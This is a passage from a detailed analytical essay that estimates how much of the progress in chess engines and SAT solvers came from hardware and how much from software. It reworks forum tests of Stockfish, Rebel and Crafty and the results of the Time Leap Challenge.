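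There is good reason to distrust the MIPS conversion. According to speeds that hippke cited in reply to a reader, Stockfish 9 searched about 47 nodes per million rated instructions on a Ryzen 1800 but only 20 on a 150 MHz Pentium. Estimating the Pentium's search speed from the Ryzen's would therefore give more than twice the true figure. General benchmarks can mislead even for more recent processors. In a comparison on rebel13.nl, an i5-4690K from 2014 scored 82% higher than an i7-860 from 2009 on PassMark's single-thread test but ran Stockfish only 17% faster.

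The date also depends heavily on how long each move takes. At 22.5 seconds a move, searching 83,000 nodes requires about 3,700 NPS. In a classical game like those Kasparov played against Deep Blue, a player has about three minutes per move, so 460 NPS is enough. hippke's list of measured speeds for Stockfish 8 includes:

- 1,000 NPS on a 33 MHz 386 (1989)
- 6,200 NPS on a 75 MHz Pentium (1995)
- 127,000 NPS on a 500 MHz Pentium III (1999)

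A speed of 3,700 NPS lies between the speeds of the 386 and the Pentium, which suggests a date of about 1993. A speed of 460 NPS is less than half that of the 386, so the date would be before 1989.

Neither calculation gives 1997. Interpolating between the Pentium and the Pentium III gives about 28,000 NPS for a 1997 PC, which would search 83,000 nodes in three seconds and 5 million in three minutes. On the ladder, 5 million nodes corresponds to a rating of about 3270, so 1997 seems too late for a classical game, even allowing for an error of a factor of a few.

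### Kasparov's rating is on a different scale

Dates before 1989 are doubtful for another reason. Kasparov's 2850 is a rating from the international chess federation, FIDE, and is based on games between people, while the ladder uses CCRL's ratings, which are based on games between engines.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, thought CCRL's ratings were low by human standards at this level. Around the year 2000, some engines had performed at roughly 2700 in serious games against people. CCRL rated those engines somewhat lower, even though it ran them on much faster hardware. Kaufman concluded that an engine that CCRL rated 2700 or 2800 would probably outperform a person with the same rating by 200 points or more. In that case, Kasparov's level would be about 2650 on the ladder, which takes only 29,000 nodes per move. Hyatt argued instead that engine ratings had always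 been inflated, because the best programs gain points by beating weaker ones.

Direct evidence from games against people is scarce. Komodo played four games against the grandmaster Sergei Erenburg, whose rating was a little under 2600. Erenburg had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and Komodo had a thirtieth of that on one core of a laptop. Komodo won 3½–½, even though Erenburg had the white pieces in every game. Kaufman calculated that this was equivalent to Komodo running at about 60,000 NPS with normal thinking time. From this he estimated that Stockfish 11 would need about 5,000 NPS to play at 2600. Laskos estimated that Stockfish 11 would play at 2700 or higher at the same speed, and argued that an engine's lead over another engine can be almost twice its lead over a person.

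When Stockfish's developers released version 11 in 2020, they estimated that it could play the human champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the champion's classical thinking time on a modern four-core processor. If the champion has three minutes per move, Stockfish would have 0.18 seconds. At about 8 million nodes per second, typical of the faster four-thread results in rebel13.nl's list, it would search about 1.4 million nodes in that time.

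| Basis | Strength | Nodes per move | NPS needed for three-minute moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 | 2850 | 83,000 | 460 |
| Laskos, Stockfish 11 | at least 2700 | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Stockfish's developers, version 11 | human champion | 1.4 million | 8,000 |

The last two figures are judgements, probably cautious ones. They imply an early Pentium of about 1995, whereas the ladder implies a computer slower than a 386.

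Two rough tests at about the speed of a 486 also gave moderate results. One appears in a 2016 discussion, Lejeune's *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*. A contributor called bnemias ran Stockfish 6 at 5,000 NPS on a small processor that he considered very close to a 50 MHz 486 for chess. Stockfish scored 12½ out of 14 against MChess, a program from the early 1990s, running at 300,000 NPS. He recalled that MChess ran at about 2,000 NPS on a real 50 MHz 486 and played at roughly 2400. He guessed that Stockfish would reach 2600 to 2800 on similar hardware.

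In the other test, described by Paloma, syzygy and colleagues in *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, a contributor, MikeB, modified Stockfish to use only 1/2,400 of its normal thinking time. In 40 games against Zappa 1.1, rated 2604 on CCRL's list, it performed at 2722, with a margin of error of 90 points. The games allowed one minute plus one second per move, so the modified Stockfish had roughly a millisecond per move, which is too short to be sure it stopped on time.

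The evidence suggests that a modern engine could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from the first half of the 1990s. hippke's date of 1994 falls within this range, although it relies on MIPS conversion, the weaker of the two methods.

### Memory, old instructions and Leela

Shortening the thinking time imitates a slower processor but leaves the rest of the computer modern. hippke reported keeping the memory constant at 1 gigabyte and acknowledged that this may be unrealistic for very old machines. According to bnemias, a 486 PC could hold no more than 32 megabytes, though some unusual models supported 256. One contributor to Lejeune's discussion offered a 75 MHz 486 laptop with less than 12 megabytes of memory for testing.

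Stockfish lost 48 points with a 1-megabyte hash table, but in much longer searches than a 486 could manage. A search of 83,000 nodes has far fewer results to store, so limiting the table to a few megabytes would probably weaken Stockfish only slightly. The limit would have more effect as the node budget grows.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for engines that use neural networks. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* by hammerklavier and bnemias, another contributor, syzygy, considered whether Stockfish 12 could run on a 486 with its network. Hard disks of the early 1990s typically held 40 megabytes or more, enough to store the network file. But running the program would take at least 32 megabytes of memory, more than most 486 computers had. Stockfish 8 avoids this problem because it has no network.

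A modern program also has to avoid instructions that old processors lack. Programmers can compile Stockfish for a 486 on a new computer by telling the compiler which processor to target. But bnemias found that turning off the newer instructions was not enough, because every library the program includes must also suit the old processor. Stockfish's source code also needs a recent compiler, and the resulting program may call functions that old versions of Windows don't have. hammerklavier eventually found a combination that worked. Contributors measured Stockfish 6 at about 1,000 NPS on a 33 MHz 386, 2,000 on a 33 MHz 486 and 6,000 on a 75 MHz Pentium.

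These speeds were measured with Stockfish 8, which was written for modern processors. hippke thought that rewriting it for old hardware might make it a few times faster. If so, estimates based on the measured speeds give a somewhat later date for its level of play than was possible.

Leela does worse on slow processors, although it plays very well for the number of nodes it searches. Meloni found that it exceeded 2200 points with one node per move, when it cannot consider the opponent's reply, and reached about 3000 with 100 nodes. In a match Mike ran for *Leela vs Stockfish* (2019), Leela with one node scored 48½–4½ against Stockfish 10 with 750 nodes. But an old processor runs Leela's large network very slowly. hippke estimated that Leela would reach about 3000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium in tournament conditions, and that Stockfish 8 would need only about half as much compute to reach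 the same level. Some networks would be too large for an old computer to run.

### Do modern search techniques help at 500 nodes a second?

Slowing down a modern engine shows how its current methods perform with little time. Programmers disagree about how much those methods would have helped on the smallest machines. The argument resumed in October 2025 in the thread *The future of computer chess* (2025), which includes posts by Matovic and syzygy.

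Thorsten Czub asked whether today's programmers could beat the Mephisto Nigel Short, a dedicated chess computer, on its own hardware. It had a 5 MHz 6502, an 8-bit processor, with 64 kilobytes of ROM and 8 kilobytes of RAM. SSDF rated it at 1950. Its programmer, Ed Schröder, estimated it searched 500 to 600 nodes a second.

Schröder thought that modern search techniques would add about 100 points. He named several that he said were unknown at the time:

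- Reductions search unpromising moves less deeply. Late move reductions apply this to moves that come late in the engine's ordering.
- Futility pruning skips moves that are very unlikely to raise the score enough to matter.
- Null-move search lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the position is still good, the engine assumes that it can safely stop there.

He argued that these techniques are truly strong only in deep searches, which such a slow processor cannot reach. A useful hash table would not fit into 8 kilobytes either. Uri Blass estimated a gain of at least 200 points, because programmers have also learned to evaluate positions better. He added that nobody would do the work without being paid.

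Srdja Matovic was more optimistic and thought a skilled programmer could adapt PeSTO, an engine with a very simple evaluation, to a 6502 with 64 kilobytes and beat all the classic programs with it. A chess program he had tried to write for an Atari with that processor ran extremely slowly. Modern searches are recursive, meaning the search function calls itself for each new position and has to store where it left off. The 6502 has very little room for this, so syzygy expected that a programmer would have to restructure the search.

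The participants also disagreed about what counts as software progress. In another part of the thread *The future of computer chess* (Czub, syzygy and Kaan, 2025), Czub suggested that an idea that needs more memory than the old computer had may be hardware progress. Christopher Whittington, an engine author since the days of 8-bit computers, agreed that most of the progress had depended on hardware. He argued that more memory and speed had made entirely new methods possible, and that the 6502 processor could not even multiply. syzygy replied that by this standard there had been no software progress since Alan Turing's work in 1948. He pointed to Zhukov's match against Fruit, where both engines ran on the same kind of processor and the newer one had a thousandth of the older one's time. He accepted that hardware had also helped programmers by letting them test each change in many fast games.

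Zhukov's match also bears on Schröder's claim about slow searches. At 500 to 600 nodes a second, a three-minute search covers 90,000 to 108,000 nodes. That is about half the number Stockfish used to beat Fruit, and hippke's ladder gives a rating of about 2870 to 2920 for a search of that size. At tournament speed, even the Nigel Short searched many more than the few thousand nodes per move at which Feh had argued that advanced search techniques cannot help.

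Blass (2025) reports in *The future of computer chess* that Schröder proposed settling the question with a match in which both programs search the same number of nodes. Such a match would compare the programs' search and evaluation, but it would give the modern one a large advantage in computation. Stockfish searches only about 1,000 nodes a second on a 33 MHz 386, a 32-bit processor. On a 5 MHz 6502, which has to process Stockfish's 64-bit board representation in eight pieces, it would search far fewer than 500 nodes a second. A fair test of Czub's challenge would require an engine written for the 6502 and limited to the same number of processor cycles and the same 8 kilobytes.

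## Giving an old engine the time budget of a modern computer

Slowing a modern engine to 1990s speed tests how well current methods play with little computation. The opposite test gives an old engine far more computation than its programmers had. Christiano asked for both tests in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result.

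### Two matches and two ratios

Christiano measures an engine by the compute it needs to reach a fixed level of play. If a new engine needs a hundredth of the compute an old one does, software has improved by a factor of 100. But the factor depends on the level chosen, because programmers tune each engine for the computers of their day. At a modern level of play, a new engine benefits both from ideas that would help on any computer and from ideas that help only in large searches. Christiano wanted to measure these two benefits separately.

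He proposed two matches:

- **On the old budget:** the old engine gets the compute of its own day, and the tester cuts the new engine's compute until the two are equally strong.
- **On the new budget:** the new engine gets a modern amount of compute, and the tester raises the old engine's compute until the two are equally strong.

In his example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old budget, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new budget. Better software then accounts for a factor of 100, and adaptation to bigger computers accounts for the remaining factor of 100.

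The two ratios would be equal if every doubling of compute helped both engines by the same amount, but they differ if the old engine gains less from extra compute. For example, suppose each extra ply multiplies an old engine's work by 6 and a new engine's by 1.5. With 1,000 times the compute, the old engine would search about 4 plies deeper and the new one about 17.

Christiano noted that the match on the old budget is also biased, because it understates software progress if programmers have stopped working on engines for small computers. He therefore wanted the tester to use whichever modern engine plays best on a small computer, even if it is not the current champion.

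He also asked for three controls. A third engine should play both of the others, because the result of a direct match can depend on how the two engines' styles interact. When the new engine runs on the old budget, it should have only as much memory as the old computer had. The unit of compute should be linear, so that a ratio of 100 means 100 times the work.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

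hippke ran several such tests for *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The easiest used two versions of one engine, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. For each year hippke chose a processor that cost less than $1,000. Stockfish searches about 10 million positions a second on the older one and 78 million on the newer one, so hardware improved by a factor of about 8.

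Stockfish 3 needed 30 to 35 times as much thinking time as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, and hippke settled on 32. With 8 times as much, Stockfish 3 made up 189 Elo points. These were fast games of 30 seconds or less, and hippke assumed without testing that longer games would give similar results.

hippke also tried cutting the newer version's compute. When Stockfish 3 had 10 million nodes per move, Stockfish 13 drew level with 375,000, a ratio of 27. That is close to 32, which would mean that adaptation to bigger computers contributed little between these versions. But hippke played only ten games at this setting, so the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large.

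hippke estimated hardware's share of the progress by dividing the 189 points by the rating gap between the two versions. Stockfish's developers, who test versions against each other, put the gap at 631 points. CCRL, whose engines play many different opponents, puts it at 379. These gaps give a share of 30–50%.

This division uses the wrong total, because both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware and so measure only software progress. The total progress from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 computer to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 computer is the software gap plus the hardware gain. On CCRL's scale that is 379 + 189 = 568 points, of which hardware contributed 33%. With the developers' figure, the total is 820 points and hardware's share is 23%. These shares may still be slightly high, because the newer processor has 16 cores and the older one has four, and extra cores help an engine less than extra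 time.

### Why self-play inflates ratings

The difference between 631 and 379 is an example of self-play inflation. Two versions of an engine share most of their evaluation and search, so the newer one finds nearly everything the older one does and a little more, and it can regularly turn that small advantage into wins. An unrelated opponent has different strengths and weaknesses, which partly hide the improvement.

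hippke's time tests also fit the smaller gap better. Thirty-two times the compute is five doublings, which closed the whole gap, and the first three doublings closed 189 points. The last two must therefore have closed 190 points on CCRL's scale or 442 on the developers' scale. Each doubling usually adds less than the one before, so 442 is not believable. Even 190 looks a little high, so either the 32 or the 189 is probably somewhat off.

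Playing an engine against a slower copy of itself can inflate the measured gains from hardware in the same way. Robert Hyatt avoided this by playing old and new versions of Crafty against the same group of other engines. His method also meets Christiano's request for a reference opponent.

### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

Eight years is a short interval, so hippke and Christiano also wanted an engine from the 1990s. Both favoured Fritz, the 1995 world champion, but versions from before 2001 do not support the interface that modern match programs use. hippke instead chose Rebel 6.0, which its author, Ed Schröder, had converted to that interface.

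With 40 moves in 15 minutes on a modern computer, Rebel was about as strong as Stockfish 13 with 20,000 nodes per move. hippke gave Rebel's budget as 16 million nodes, 800 times as many. hippke calculated both figures by multiplying thinking time by the same speed, 750,000 nodes a second, rather than using Rebel's own node count, so they represent 21 seconds for Rebel and 0.026 seconds for Stockfish. The ratio therefore compares times on one processor, which is better evidence than a comparison of nodes. Rebel's own count would also be a poor unit. In Rebel's *More stories*, Schröder recalls that he once counted quiescence nodes twice, after a reviewer had judged a new version by its nodes per second.

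Don Dailey had tried a similar test in the 2010 thread with Corbit. He played Genius 3, from 1994, against the modern engine Robbolito and kept increasing Genius's time advantage. Robbolito won both games in which Genius had 500 times as much time as Robbolito. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest a ratio in the hundreds is realistic.

It is much harder to find out how much compute Rebel needs to match Stockfish at full strength. If Stockfish had about 2 seconds per move, giving Rebel even 800 times as long would mean 28 minutes per move. hippke therefore gave both engines equal time and tried to measure the remaining gap. Rebel lost all of the first 1,000 games.

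For a second attempt, hippke rented a server with a Xeon Platinum 8124M processor and ran 18 games at once. Each engine had one thread, 128 megabytes of memory, and 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move. Rebel won none of the 1,911 games and drew 18, all as White. From these results, hippke calculated a gap of 941 points, with a margin of error of 63.

The rest of the calculation was:

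1. Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 at this setting, so Rebel's was 3630 − 941 = 2689.
2. On a 90 MHz Pentium, Rebel 6.0 had a rating of 2415 on the Swedish list, SSDF. Modern hardware had therefore added 274 points.
3. The total distance from Rebel on the Pentium to Stockfish on the modern computer was 3630 − 2415 = 1,215 points.
4. Hardware's share was 274/1,215, or 23%, which left 77% for software.

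### Recalculating Rebel's budget

hippke believed that Rebel had 17.5 million nodes per move on the server and 90,000 on the Pentium, an increase of about 200 times. hippke asked why so much extra compute had added only 274 points. The explanation is that both figures are wrong.

The server's time control allows an average of 60/40 + 0.6 = 2.1 seconds per move over 40 moves. Each core searched 1.5 million nodes a second in hippke's speed test, so the budget was 2.1 × 1.5 million = 3.15 million nodes, not 17.5 million. The larger figure probably comes from the ladder in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, where 17.5 million nodes took 2.24 seconds on an assumed four-core computer about five times as fast as one core of the server.

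SSDF's time control allows two hours for 40 moves, or 180 seconds per move. Searching 90,000 nodes in that time requires only 500 NPS, about the speed of the 5 MHz Mephisto Nigel Short. Hyatt estimated in the thread with Corbit that Crafty searched about 20,000 NPS on a 90 MHz Pentium, which gives 3.6 million nodes per move, or 40 times as many. Rebel may have been faster or slower than Crafty, but a leading commercial program would not have been 40 times slower.

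Comparing running times removes the need to know Rebel's node count. In the thread with Corbit, Dailey used published timings of Rebel to estimate that one core of a fast 2010 processor was 100 times as fast as the Pentium. His estimate looks reasonable, since a 1,000 MHz PC was already 15 to 20 times as fast as the Pentium in the benchmark that Rebel's makers collected. The server's cores are newer than Dailey's processor, so they could be up to 200 times as fast as the Pentium.

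| | hippke's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per move on the server | 17.5 million nodes | 2.1 seconds, equal to 210–420 seconds on the Pentium |
| Budget per move on the Pentium | 90,000 nodes | 180 seconds |
| Increase | 194 times | 1.2–2.3 times |

The increase would be even smaller if Rebel also searched during its opponent's turn in SSDF's games, which hippke thinks is equivalent to having about 30% more time.

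So the match tested Rebel with roughly as much computation as it had in 1995. It is still good evidence that Stockfish 13 is vastly stronger than Rebel on that budget. It does not support the 23% share for hardware, because Rebel hardly benefited from the modern computer. To get that benefit, it would have needed about 180 seconds per move on the server.

The ratio of 800 also holds, because it depends only on thinking times, but it applies to a larger budget than Rebel had in 1995. The computer in that test was half as fast as a core of the server, so 21 seconds on it equals roughly 1,000 to 2,100 seconds on the Pentium, or 6 to 12 times the old budget. Judging by Hyatt's tests of Crafty, cutting Rebel's time by a factor of 8 might lower its rating by about 240 points. On hippke's ladder, Stockfish loses 201 points when its budget falls from 17,100 nodes to 8,500, so it would need only about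 8,000 or 9,000 nodes to match the slower Rebel. On the 1995 budget, the ratio was probably between 200 and 300. This is a rough estimate, but it fits the pattern Christiano expected, a larger ratio at a higher level of play.

### A gap estimated from 18 draws

A gain of 274 points is far too large for a 1.2 to 2.3 times increase in computation. According to SSDF, Rebel 6.0 was rated 2321 on a 486 processor in April 1995. By September it was rated 2431 on the Pentium, according to a list quoted in *Chess Genius 3 Beat Kasparov on a Pentium 90?*, so a full generation of hardware was worth about 110 points. *Shredder tops the ratings lists* (Karlsson, 2002) gives a much later version, Rebel Century 4.0, only 2675 points on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. Rebel 6.0 is very unlikely to have reached 2689 with about a tenth of that computation.

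Some of the error may come from the match itself. Eighteen draws in 1,911 games give 9 points, a score of 0.0047, which the Elo formula converts into a gap of 930 Elo, close to hippke's 941. Halving the number of draws would have raised the gap by 120 Elo, and doubling it would have lowered the gap by the same amount. Dailey had warned about this sensitivity in the thread with Corbit. In a 100-game match, one draw implies a gap of 920 Elo and two draws imply 798.

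In the same exchange, Hyatt raised the more basic objection that Elo is unsuitable for opponents hundreds of points apart. He recommended connecting them through a chain of engines of intermediate strength. Estimates of very large gaps depend on the formula's exact shape where the weaker side almost never wins, and few games test it there. Before the match, hippke expected a gap of 1,129 points to produce one draw in 2,199 games, whereas the standard formula gives about one in 333.

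The games were probably not independent either. Because hippke used no opening book, each game began from the normal starting position, and many may have followed the same moves. Rebel had White in all 18 draws, so the draws could come from a few lines of play. If so, the margin of 63 points is too small.

Rebel drew none of the first 1,000 games, which is another reason for caution. At the later match's draw rate, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 12,000, so something must have changed between the two runs. One possibility is the version of Stockfish, because hippke's example command for the first run uses Stockfish 14.

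### Joining two rating lists

The other problem is that the calculation subtracts an SSDF rating from a rating on a different scale. Chessqueen's *Computer engioes really have advanced* includes a table of old SSDF ratings, which shows that the 2415 comes from that list. The 3630 for Stockfish 13 apparently comes from CCRL. The two lists have different opponents and no common zero point, so part of the 274 points may come from the difference between their scales.

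hippke's own choice of rating for Stockfish 13 also varied. The original post used 3544, which is 86 points lower. With that figure, hardware's gain falls from 274 points to 188 and its share from 23% to 17%.

SSDF's later results suggest an even lower figure. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives Stockfish 12 about 3549 points on an eight-core Ryzen 1800X. At SSDF's slow time control, it had several hundred times as much computation per move as Stockfish 13 had in hippke's match. If the extra computation was worth 150 points more than the improvement between the two versions, Stockfish 13 would have about 3400 points on SSDF's scale at hippke's setting. Rebel would then have 3400 − 941 = 2459, only 44 points more than on the Pentium, which is about what 1.2 to 2.3 times the budget should add. The 150 points are a guess, but if they are roughly right, the difference between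 the lists could explain most of the 274.

### Books, tables and trained networks

Opening books, which store good first moves, give an engine the results of earlier computation, just as endgame tables and trained networks do. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge if producing it took more compute than the old engine's programmers could have obtained.

hippke used no opening books or endgame tables in these matches. By hippke's estimates, the largest endgame tables are worth about 50 Elo points and books very little. Hyatt, who posts as bob, in *Final results*, thought that a book could easily change an engine's rating by 100 points in either direction. Leaving both out is therefore sensible, whoever is right.

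Memory was not matched as carefully. Rebel had 128 megabytes on the server, whereas SSDF's 90 MHz Pentiums had only 8 to 16 megabytes, according to the *SSDF Hardware and Change Log* (2019). hippke considered the effect of hash table size very small, perhaps a few points for Stockfish. Any benefit to Rebel from the extra memory would count as a hardware gain.

The network is harder to exclude than books and tables. Stockfish's developers include it in the program file by default, as *Stockfish NNUE* explains, so it remains when those are turned off. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*, describes training the network on evaluations of millions of positions, with each evaluation produced by a moderately deep search.

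Whether a programmer in 1995 had enough computing power for this depends on the number of training positions and how many nodes were searched for each. Suppose each position took a search of 10,000 nodes. A 90 MHz Pentium running Stockfish at about 7,400 NPS would need five months to produce data for 10 million positions, so a few PCs could have done it. A billion positions would take one Pentium 43 years. Training would take additional time.

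Christiano therefore preferred a version of Stockfish from before August 2020, when the developers added its neural network. Stockfish 13 came out after that, so hippke's results for it include some later training compute.

Older versions also benefit somewhat from later compute. Developers choose the numbers in a hand-written evaluation by playing thousands of test games after each change. At one minute per game, a test of 30,000 games takes one processor three weeks. A programmer with a single Pentium could have run very few tests of that size.

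One reader of Christiano's post argued that neural networks make the comparison misleading. The reader's example was KataGo, a Go engine that plays better on one processor core, with almost no search, than older programs did on large clusters of computers. Most of its strength comes from training that old hardware could not have handled, so a test that measures only the compute used during play would count progress that required new hardware as software progress. Christiano agreed that this would be a problem if neural network research worked quite differently from other software research, but he had seen no evidence that it did.

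### Hardware's share of progress

In 2010, Hyatt reached nearly the opposite conclusion from hippke. He ran Crafty 10.18 from 1995 and Crafty 23.4 from 2010 on the same modern hardware, with 30,000 games in each run. The new version was 360 points stronger, which he took as the software gain. He then halved the old version's time twice, and it lost 76 points the first time and 88 the second.

To estimate the hardware gain, he compared 20,000 NPS on a 90 MHz Pentium with 30 million on a six-core processor. He used his own rule to allow for the inefficiency of extra cores:

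speed-up = 1 + (number of cores − 1) × 0.7

This gives a speedup of 4.5 for six cores and reduces 30 million NPS to an effective 22.5 million, about 1,100 times the Pentium's speed. Hyatt rounded this down to 1,024, or ten doublings. At 80 points per doubling, hardware accounted for 800 of the 1,160 points gained, or 69%. He had measured only two of the ten doublings and did not much trust the totals, but he expected the ratio to hold.

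The contributor rbarreira objected that the test measured progress in Crafty, not in computer chess. Crafty had been close to the best programs in the mid-1990s, but Hyatt accepted that by 2010 it was 200 to 300 points behind Rybka. Adding those points to the software gain lowers hardware's share to between 55% and 59%. Dailey's single-core speed ratio of 100, which is 6.6 doublings and worth 530 points, would lower it further.

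| Comparison | Hardware gain | Software gain | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1995–2010 | 800 | 360 | 69% |
| The same, with Rybka's lead added | 800 | 560–660 | 55–59% |
| The same, with Dailey's speed ratio | 530 | 560–660 | 45–49% |
| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 189 | 379–631 | 23–33% |

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She judged the evidence very noisy but consistent with hardware causing about half of that gain. An older estimate credited faster hardware with 200 points for each extra ply it made possible. Grace thought this was too generous, because it would leave almost no software progress from 1978 to 1989, which she found implausible.

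The percentages credited to hardware and software also depend on the order in which the tester adds the improvements. Suppose an old engine is rated 2400 on an old computer and 2800 on a new one, while a new engine is rated 3300 and 3500 on the same two computers. The total gain is 1,100 points. Changing the computer first adds 400 points, so hardware gets 36%. Changing the engine first leaves only 200 points for the computer, so hardware gets 18%. Neither order is more correct. hippke suggested measuring all four combinations of engine and computer, which would show the difference.

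Hardware's share of the progress also depends on the interval measured, because each doubling of compute adds less than the one before. Suppose software adds 40 points a year and computers double in speed every two years. The first doubling adds 100 points, the next 90, then 80, and so on. In the first ten years hardware and software each add 400 points, so hardware's share is 50%. In the next ten years software adds another 400 but hardware adds only 150, so hardware's share is 27%. Over the full 20 years it is 41%.

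hippke explained the difference between the Stockfish and Rebel results in this way, with a hardware share of about 50% over 10 years and 22% over 25. The reasoning is sound, but those two results cannot confirm it. The 50% leaves the hardware gain out of the total, and the 22% relies on the wrong budget for Rebel.

A direct match can avoid percentages. In the thread with Corbit, Dailey suggested playing a new engine on an old computer against an old engine on a new one, with equal time. SSDF ran something similar with engines only a few years apart. According to a post by Uri Blass in *Hardware vs Software*, Rybka 3 on a single-core 1.2 GHz Athlon scored 20–19 against Deep Shredder 11 and 20–20 against Zappa Mexico II, both running on a four-core 2.4 GHz processor. Blass concluded that three years of software progress were worth more than a factor of ten in hardware. Each match has a margin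 of error of about 90 rating points, so the exact factor is uncertain.

Christiano also compares software and hardware progress using ratios instead of percentages. After seeing hippke's later graphs for Fritz, he estimated that modern software would have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on compute, while modern hardware would have cut that spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. By that measure, hardware progress was much more important. Software progress was more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because no affordable amount of hardware would bring a 1995 engine up to that standard.

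### Is chess a fair sample?

One of the critics who called chess unusual argued that its long record is a sign that progress was slow and that no single discovery solved the problem. The critic added that in some other fields, one paper has cut the compute required by 20 orders of magnitude. In others, programmers knew good methods from the start, and nearly all later progress came from hardware. Chess was chosen because it is easy to measure, so its results are no evidence of where future AI belongs in that range.

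Christiano replied that he knew of very few huge breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about. He also thought machine learning, like chess, had advanced through many small tricks. In his view, chess and image recognition differed mainly in how performance was measured. Chess has kept one scale of performance, whereas image recognition researchers kept moving to harder tasks. He was willing to pay for similar studies of other problems, such as factoring large numbers.

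Grace's survey gives him some support. In many of the six areas she examined, including Go and physics simulation, software gains were 50–100% as large as hardware gains. But she warned that her sample was biased towards problems where progress is easy to measure, and that authors often report on an algorithm because it has improved quickly. Her results make chess look less unusual among measurable problems, but they do not resolve the critic's point about problems that are hard to measure.

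## Running programs on the old machines themselves

The tests of Rebel and Stockfish ran on modern computers, so their results depend on how well the testers converted thinking time from one machine to another. Running a program on the old machine makes this conversion unnecessary, because the measured time already includes the effects of slow memory, small caches and missing processor instructions. It also provides a way to check a conversion. If a program does equally well on the old machine and on a new one with a converted time limit, the conversion is sound for that program.

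The best-documented test of this kind used SAT solvers instead of chess engines.

### SAT solving

A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one part of each clause must hold. For example, the clauses "*a* or *b*", "not *a* or *b*" and "not *b* or *c*" all hold when *b* and *c* are true. Adding "not *b* or not *c*" makes the formula unsatisfiable, because *b* must be true whatever *a* is, and *c* would then have to be both true and false. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of values, far too many to try one by one. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey in a computing magazine, lists uses of SAT such as checking hardware and software designs.

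Solvers of the early 1990s guessed a value for one variable, derived what followed, and undid the guess when they reached a contradiction. Most later solvers also use clause learning. After a contradiction, the solver finds which guesses caused it and adds a clause ruling out that combination, so it does not try the same combination again elsewhere in the search.

### The Time Leap Challenge

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. The 1999 computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III and 1.5 gigabytes of memory, and the 2019 computer had two 2.6 GHz Xeon Silver 4112 processors and 128 gigabytes. Each solver tried the same 200 problems on each machine, with limits of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The table gives the number of problems each solver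 solved on each machine, taken from the paper's corrected 2021 version.

| Solver | Year | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| Average of the old solvers | | 41 | 91 |
| Average of the new solvers | | 92 | 186 |
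| Solved by at least one old solver | | 53 | 134 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | | 124 | 198 |

The result is best described as a draw. Old solvers on the new machine solved an average of 91 problems, and new solvers on the old machine solved an average of 92. Fichte and colleagues saw no clear winner overall but a slight advantage for the new solvers, and concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. They also wrote that the new solvers clearly won on the best, worst and average result, but the table shows a tie at 105 for the best and leads of one or two problems for the worst and the average. The old solvers on the new machine led by 134 to 124 in the number of problems solved by at least one solver in the group.

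Later accounts differ in how closely they follow these numbers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that algorithms were just as important as hardware, which fits the table. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, algorithmic progress "dominates", which the roughly equal gains in the table don't support. A better argument for software is that it achieved about the same gain in less time, since the solvers are 13 to 16 years apart and the machines are 20 years apart.

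hippke had suggested measuring all four combinations of program and machine, and this experiment did so. Changing the machine first adds 49 problems to the average and changing the solvers then adds 96, which gives hardware 34% of the gain. Changing the solvers first adds 51 and changing the machine then adds 94, which gives hardware 65%. In the chess example, a faster computer was worth less to the newer engine. Here it was worth almost twice as much to the newer solvers.

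Clause learning probably explains part of this. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented methods from several periods in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. His plain backtracking solver solved six problems on each machine, while his clause-learning solver solved 30 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. Each extra variable can double the work of a backtracking search, so even a machine 32 times as fast might handle only five more variables in the same time.

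The MapleSat19 result is the most relevant to converting run times between machines. MapleSat19 won the 2019 solver competition. On the new machine, the numbers of problems solved by the three modern solvers differed by at most four. On the old machine, MapleSat19 solved 28 fewer problems than CaDiCaL and 33 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its design relied on large caches and other features of modern hardware. They saw no sign that it had run out of memory.

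Another possibility is that MapleSat19 needs a lot of computation before its methods help, and 900 seconds on a Pentium III was too little. Running all three solvers on the 2019 machine with a proportionally shorter time limit would help distinguish these explanations. If MapleSat19 fell behind there too, the likely cause would be too little computation. If it kept up, the cause would be something about the old machine that a shorter time limit does not reproduce.

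### Getting the programs to run

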